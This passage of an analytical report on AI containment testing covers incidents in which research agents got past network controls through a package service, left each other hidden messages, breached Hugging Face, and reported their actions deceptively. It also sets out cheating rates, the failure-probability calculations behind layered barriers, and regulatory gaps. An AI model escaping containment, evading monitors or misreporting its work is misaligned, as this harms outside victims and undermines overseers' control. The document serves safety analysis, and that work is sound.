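The biggest change is in severity, because the severity cap failed and some real harm was observed. The malicious package reached 15 systems in less than an hour before the registry's own security software removed it. At that pace it would have reached about 2,500 in a week. However, at least some of the 15 were automatic scanners that check new packages, and scanners probably arrive early, so the pace might have dropped sharply. It might also have risen if a popular program had started to use the package. Even a real observation of harm doesn't show how large the harm would have become if it hadn't been stopped.

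These cases are consistent with the first premise of the toy-version argument, that a safe test needs a limit on its harm, but they show that a test may lack the limit its designers think it has. The failures were therefore not toys in the sense the argument requires. They had real victims, and the agents met real defences. The failures were still far from catastrophic, and no agent in the three tests appears to have sought power for its own sake.

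The harm in each test presumably had some limit, but the testers hadn't chosen it and couldn't have calculated it. The limit depended partly on outsiders, such as the maintainer who refused the malicious code and the staff at Hugging Face who detected the intrusion. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The limit also depended on what the agents were trying to do. Claude only tried to finish its exercises, and most of the agents at Hugging Face were trying to understand a scorer. If they had been trying to do damage, they could have caused much more with the same access. Once an agent is outside its containment, its own propensities partly limit the harm, and those propensities are among the things the testers were trying to find out.

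## What a test of containment can establish

Before July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their containment worked. Saying that containment works can mean that the barriers are set up as specified, that they held against a particular system making a particular effort, that they would hold against a stronger system, or that the loss will stay within a known limit if they fail. A developer can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others.

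Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil often set out such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The writer must say which evidence supports which claim. A contained test of an AI system can provide a good deal of evidence about whether the barriers held, but much less about stronger systems and possible losses.

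### Four claims and the evidence for them

Inspection is the best evidence that a containment is set up as specified. Staff can compare the actual connections with the specified ones, try the paths that should be closed, and repeat both checks while the test runs. A breach doesn't always mean that the set-up departed from its specification. Anthropic's exercises did depart from theirs, but AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that was intended to supply them with software packages, so the specification itself was unsafe. A run without a breach is weak evidence that the set-up is as specified, because the agent may never have tried the paths that should be closed.

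Developers can also be wrong about which models are running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. They later found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

To show that the barriers held against a particular system, testers need a record of what the system tried and for how long. A breach disproves the claim, while a run without one supports it only up to the effort the system made. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, the barriers will hold for 100 attempts about 90% of the time but almost never for 10,000. The agent also needs a reason to try, because one that can finish its task honestly may never look for a way out. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. If the record had ended there, it would have looked like good evidence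 for the containment, but the agent then got round the controls through the package service.

Outsiders often can't judge how hard a system tried, because developers leave out the details. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 635 AI benchmarks of many kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the evaluation. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so no one else had published a check on it.

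If a weak system escapes containment, a stronger one probably will too, unless somebody repairs the fault. A weak system's failure to escape is poor evidence that a stronger one would also fail. Developers can get better evidence by testing the barriers against stronger attackers, such as human experts who know the design and get a head start. They can also choose barriers whose effectiveness depends less on the attacker's skill, for instance by using machines with no network hardware. But contained tests alone can't establish that the barriers would hold a stronger system. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, and running an existing one inside the barriers is safe only if they hold.

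To support the claim that losses would stay bounded, developers have to work out which accounts, machines and money an escaped agent could use, and how quickly people could stop it. A test run without a breach provides no evidence about this, because it doesn't test the limit on losses. A breach that does little harm shows only that the loss was small on that occasion. A complete test would cause the accident itself, because it would require a powerful system to escape and do as much harm as it could.

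Developers can still test parts of the claim, such as how fast they can halt a model. OpenAI described its current safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. At Hugging Face, the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about five a minute, so at that rate agents could take roughly three more actions in the 35 seconds after the order.

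However, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. In that hour, agents working at the July pace would take about 290 actions. By November, OpenAI had also set work to stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. The size of the loss therefore depends far more on how soon staff or monitors notice the problem than on how fast the switch works.

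A long record of success can make people careless about all four claims. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. The most likely cause was leaked fuel reaching a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The 30 years of flights were evidence only that this fault seldom caused a fire, not that the design was free of it.

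### Three barriers and one shared cause

Developers usually rely on several barriers, so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose that a containment has three barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once. The chance becomes

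0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times higher. Reliability engineers call the 5% a beta factor. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so adding barriers helps only if they are not exposed to it:

| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in a million |
| Three barriers, with 5% of failures shared | About 5 in 10,000 |
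| Four barriers, with 5% of failures shared by all four | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Three barriers, with 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three barriers with 5% of failures shared, plus one independent barrier | About 5 in a million |

Testing each barrier separately wouldn't reveal a shared cause of failure, because each barrier would fail 1% of the time with or without one. Testers would have to challenge all the barriers together. If the barriers failed jointly at a rate of 5 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 trials would still have about a 61% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers would need about 6,000 trials without a joint failure to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and about three million to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

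People who build things separately still tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program without working together. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same case about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight versions failed together. The students shared no code, but some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

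OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July, writing in its technical report that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls covering prevention, detection and mitigation. Agents had used the package service both to reach the internet and to leave each other messages, so it undermined two barriers at once. Many runs also shared one set of login details for it. OpenAI now isolates high-risk work from the network both in the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of machines, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out.

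The agent's own skill can also be a shared cause. Suppose that 99 models in every 100 get past any one barrier 0.1% of the time, and the remaining model does so 90% of the time. Averaged over all the models, each barrier still fails about 1% of the time. But the average chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0073

which is about 7,300 times the one in a million that independence would suggest. Almost all of this risk comes from a single model, even though the barriers have no parts in common. If the other 99 came first, their results would have looked excellent.

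### When a result expires

Evidence that containment held against one system becomes less relevant as systems improve. OpenAI therefore tied some of its new rules to capability. It requires expanded monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, uses tools in training or evaluation. On 7 August, it decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

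A model can also change a great deal during training while keeping the same name. The main model in the July attack, for example, probed for forbidden routes more often as its training went on, so a containment test from early in training would have been a poor guide to the later version. Waiting until public release to test would be too late, because the July attack came from inside the company. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI now uses an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

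The containment also changes over time. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it wants its own AI agents to keep testing the barriers. Suppose staff change the environment once a week, and each change has a 1% chance of opening a gap. After a year, the chance that at least one change has opened a gap is about 41%. If the staff check thoroughly every four weeks and close every gap they find, the chance that a gap is open just before a check is about 4%.

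These considerations suggest that developers should test again after switching to a new model, reaching a much later stage of training, allowing longer runs or more copies working at once, or adding any tool, permission or connection. They should do the same if someone finds a flaw in software that the containment uses, or if nobody can explain an alert. Developers also need a fixed date for retesting, because they won't notice every change that matters.

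### Repairing only what the test revealed

Closing a way out that a test reveals can leave others open. In early July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths in the package service, stopped giving new work the shared login details and restricted the requests agents could make. The day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service, and they also found a new way to leave each other messages.

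The repairs had dealt with the known routes but not with why agents were looking for them. Many tasks were still impossible to complete honestly. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board and route to the internet existed, and it had sometimes been rewarded for using forbidden routes. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how important the message board was.

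After the attack, METR called for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether a developer's planned repairs would reliably address the root causes, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators might remove parts of the training data and see what changes, to find out which training produced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's repairs in early July took two days.

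Testers can sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed. Software engineers borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to count fish in a lake. Suppose that two teams search a containment separately, and one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the faults that the first team had found (4 of 12). If it also found a third of all the faults there are, the total is

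12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The teams found 18 different faults between them, and repairing all of them would still leave about 12 in the containment. The true number remaining is probably higher, because faults that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, which makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimate too low.

If developers repair a model by training it on a scenario it failed until it passes, the pass shows mainly that the training worked on that scenario. The model may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to recognise that kind of test. To find out which, developers have to set some scenarios aside before the repair and test the model on them only afterwards.

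### Decisions that already rest on test failures

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent, an advantage that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

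To make this decision, OpenAI only needed evidence that the new model was worse than the old one in ways that matter, not an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Comparing the models on the same tests provides fairly good evidence, because any artificial features of the tests affect both, although the result could mislead if one model recognises tests more often than the other. The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If the tests exaggerated the problem, OpenAI lost some sales, but if they were accurate, it avoided giving a more deceptive agent to many people.

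A model can compare well with its predecessor and still be unsafe, because the predecessor may be unsafe too. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) points this out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He supports OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Some customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a competitor under the same pressure might decide differently. OpenAI plans to build future models from the same base model while it works on the failings. If a successor passes the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, that will be weaker evidence than a pass on new ones.

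Governments have been slower to decide what a test failure should lead to. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The list covers sabotage of a shutdown order, hiding actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. But these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The department's emergency power to order a shutdown also depends on such an incident, so a test failure alone would not trigger it.

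It is unclear whether the July attack would have counted under the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered its agents even on those servers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes another gap, that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The bill's writers may therefore not have had such a case in mind.

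Some exemption from reporting makes sense for tests, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and might try less hard if every instance led to a report. In the September capture-the-flag test, 150 runs of Claude Mythos 5 alone would have led to about 123 reports, all about imaginary victims. A narrower exemption could cover only behaviour whose effects stayed inside the test. Anything that reached a real outside system would then have to be reported, whatever the test's purpose.

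The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which somebody would have to introduce it again. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus in November, so the bill may have a better chance in the next Congress.

The European Union faces a similar question about the limits of its AI Act, which exempts research. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations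 that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers such failures. If it does, the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Otherwise, European law would have much the same gap as the American bill. A failure would escape scrutiny because it began in a test, even if it went on to harm somebody outside.

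### Whether a small breach is a reason to stop

A breach gives testers a reason to stop. They ran the system because they believed its effects would stay inside. Once something gets out, they no longer have that reason to think the test is safe, and they don't know how much harm the next breach could do. Small breaches can also come before larger ones. For example, OpenAI let its run continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

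A rule agreed in advance may also work better than a decision made on the day. Staff who want their results will usually find a reason to carry on, and the evidence from a first alert is often ambiguous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, early enough for such a rule to prevent the attack.

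The case against stopping a test whenever an agent cheats depends partly on how often testers would have to stop. AISI found that five advanced models tried to cheat in its hacking tests at rates of 8% to 14%, and described those figures as a lower bound. Even at 8%, testers would have less than a 2% chance of completing 50 independent runs without stopping. The rule would also favour companies that monitor their agents poorly, since they would find few breaches and seldom have to stop.

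Stopping can have drawbacks too. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack and restarted its largest training run only on 28 August. It reports great cost and delay to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Stopping also disrupts safety research that needs the same machines and models, although OpenAI moved that work to the new environments first. A company that stops alone may also lose ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI makes this argument and calls for companies to adopt shared safety checks, so that one company's caution doesn't simply benefit the others.

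Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify what counts as a breach and what should stop. If a model cheats inside the sandbox, testers can usually record it and continue, but any effect outside the sandbox means the containment has failed. How much to stop depends on the costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing the affected tests costs $1 million and a serious intrusion would cost $500 million. The pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of an intrusion by more than 0.2 percentage points, and after an unexplained breach that chance could easily be higher than 0.2%. Pausing all training, at a cost of $100 million, would have to lower the chance by more than 20 percentage points.

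Even a small breach is a good reason to stop the affected tests and any others that rely on the same barriers. Stopping all development is harder to justify on that basis alone. The risk of a catastrophe could justify it, but that depends on how probable a catastrophe is, and a small breach provides little information about that.

Developers who stop must also decide what would justify restarting. Closing the known routes was not enough in July. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before it restarted its largest training run in August. Requirements such as two independent layers of isolation are a better standard than a list of closed routes, because they can protect outsiders even when some routes are still unknown.
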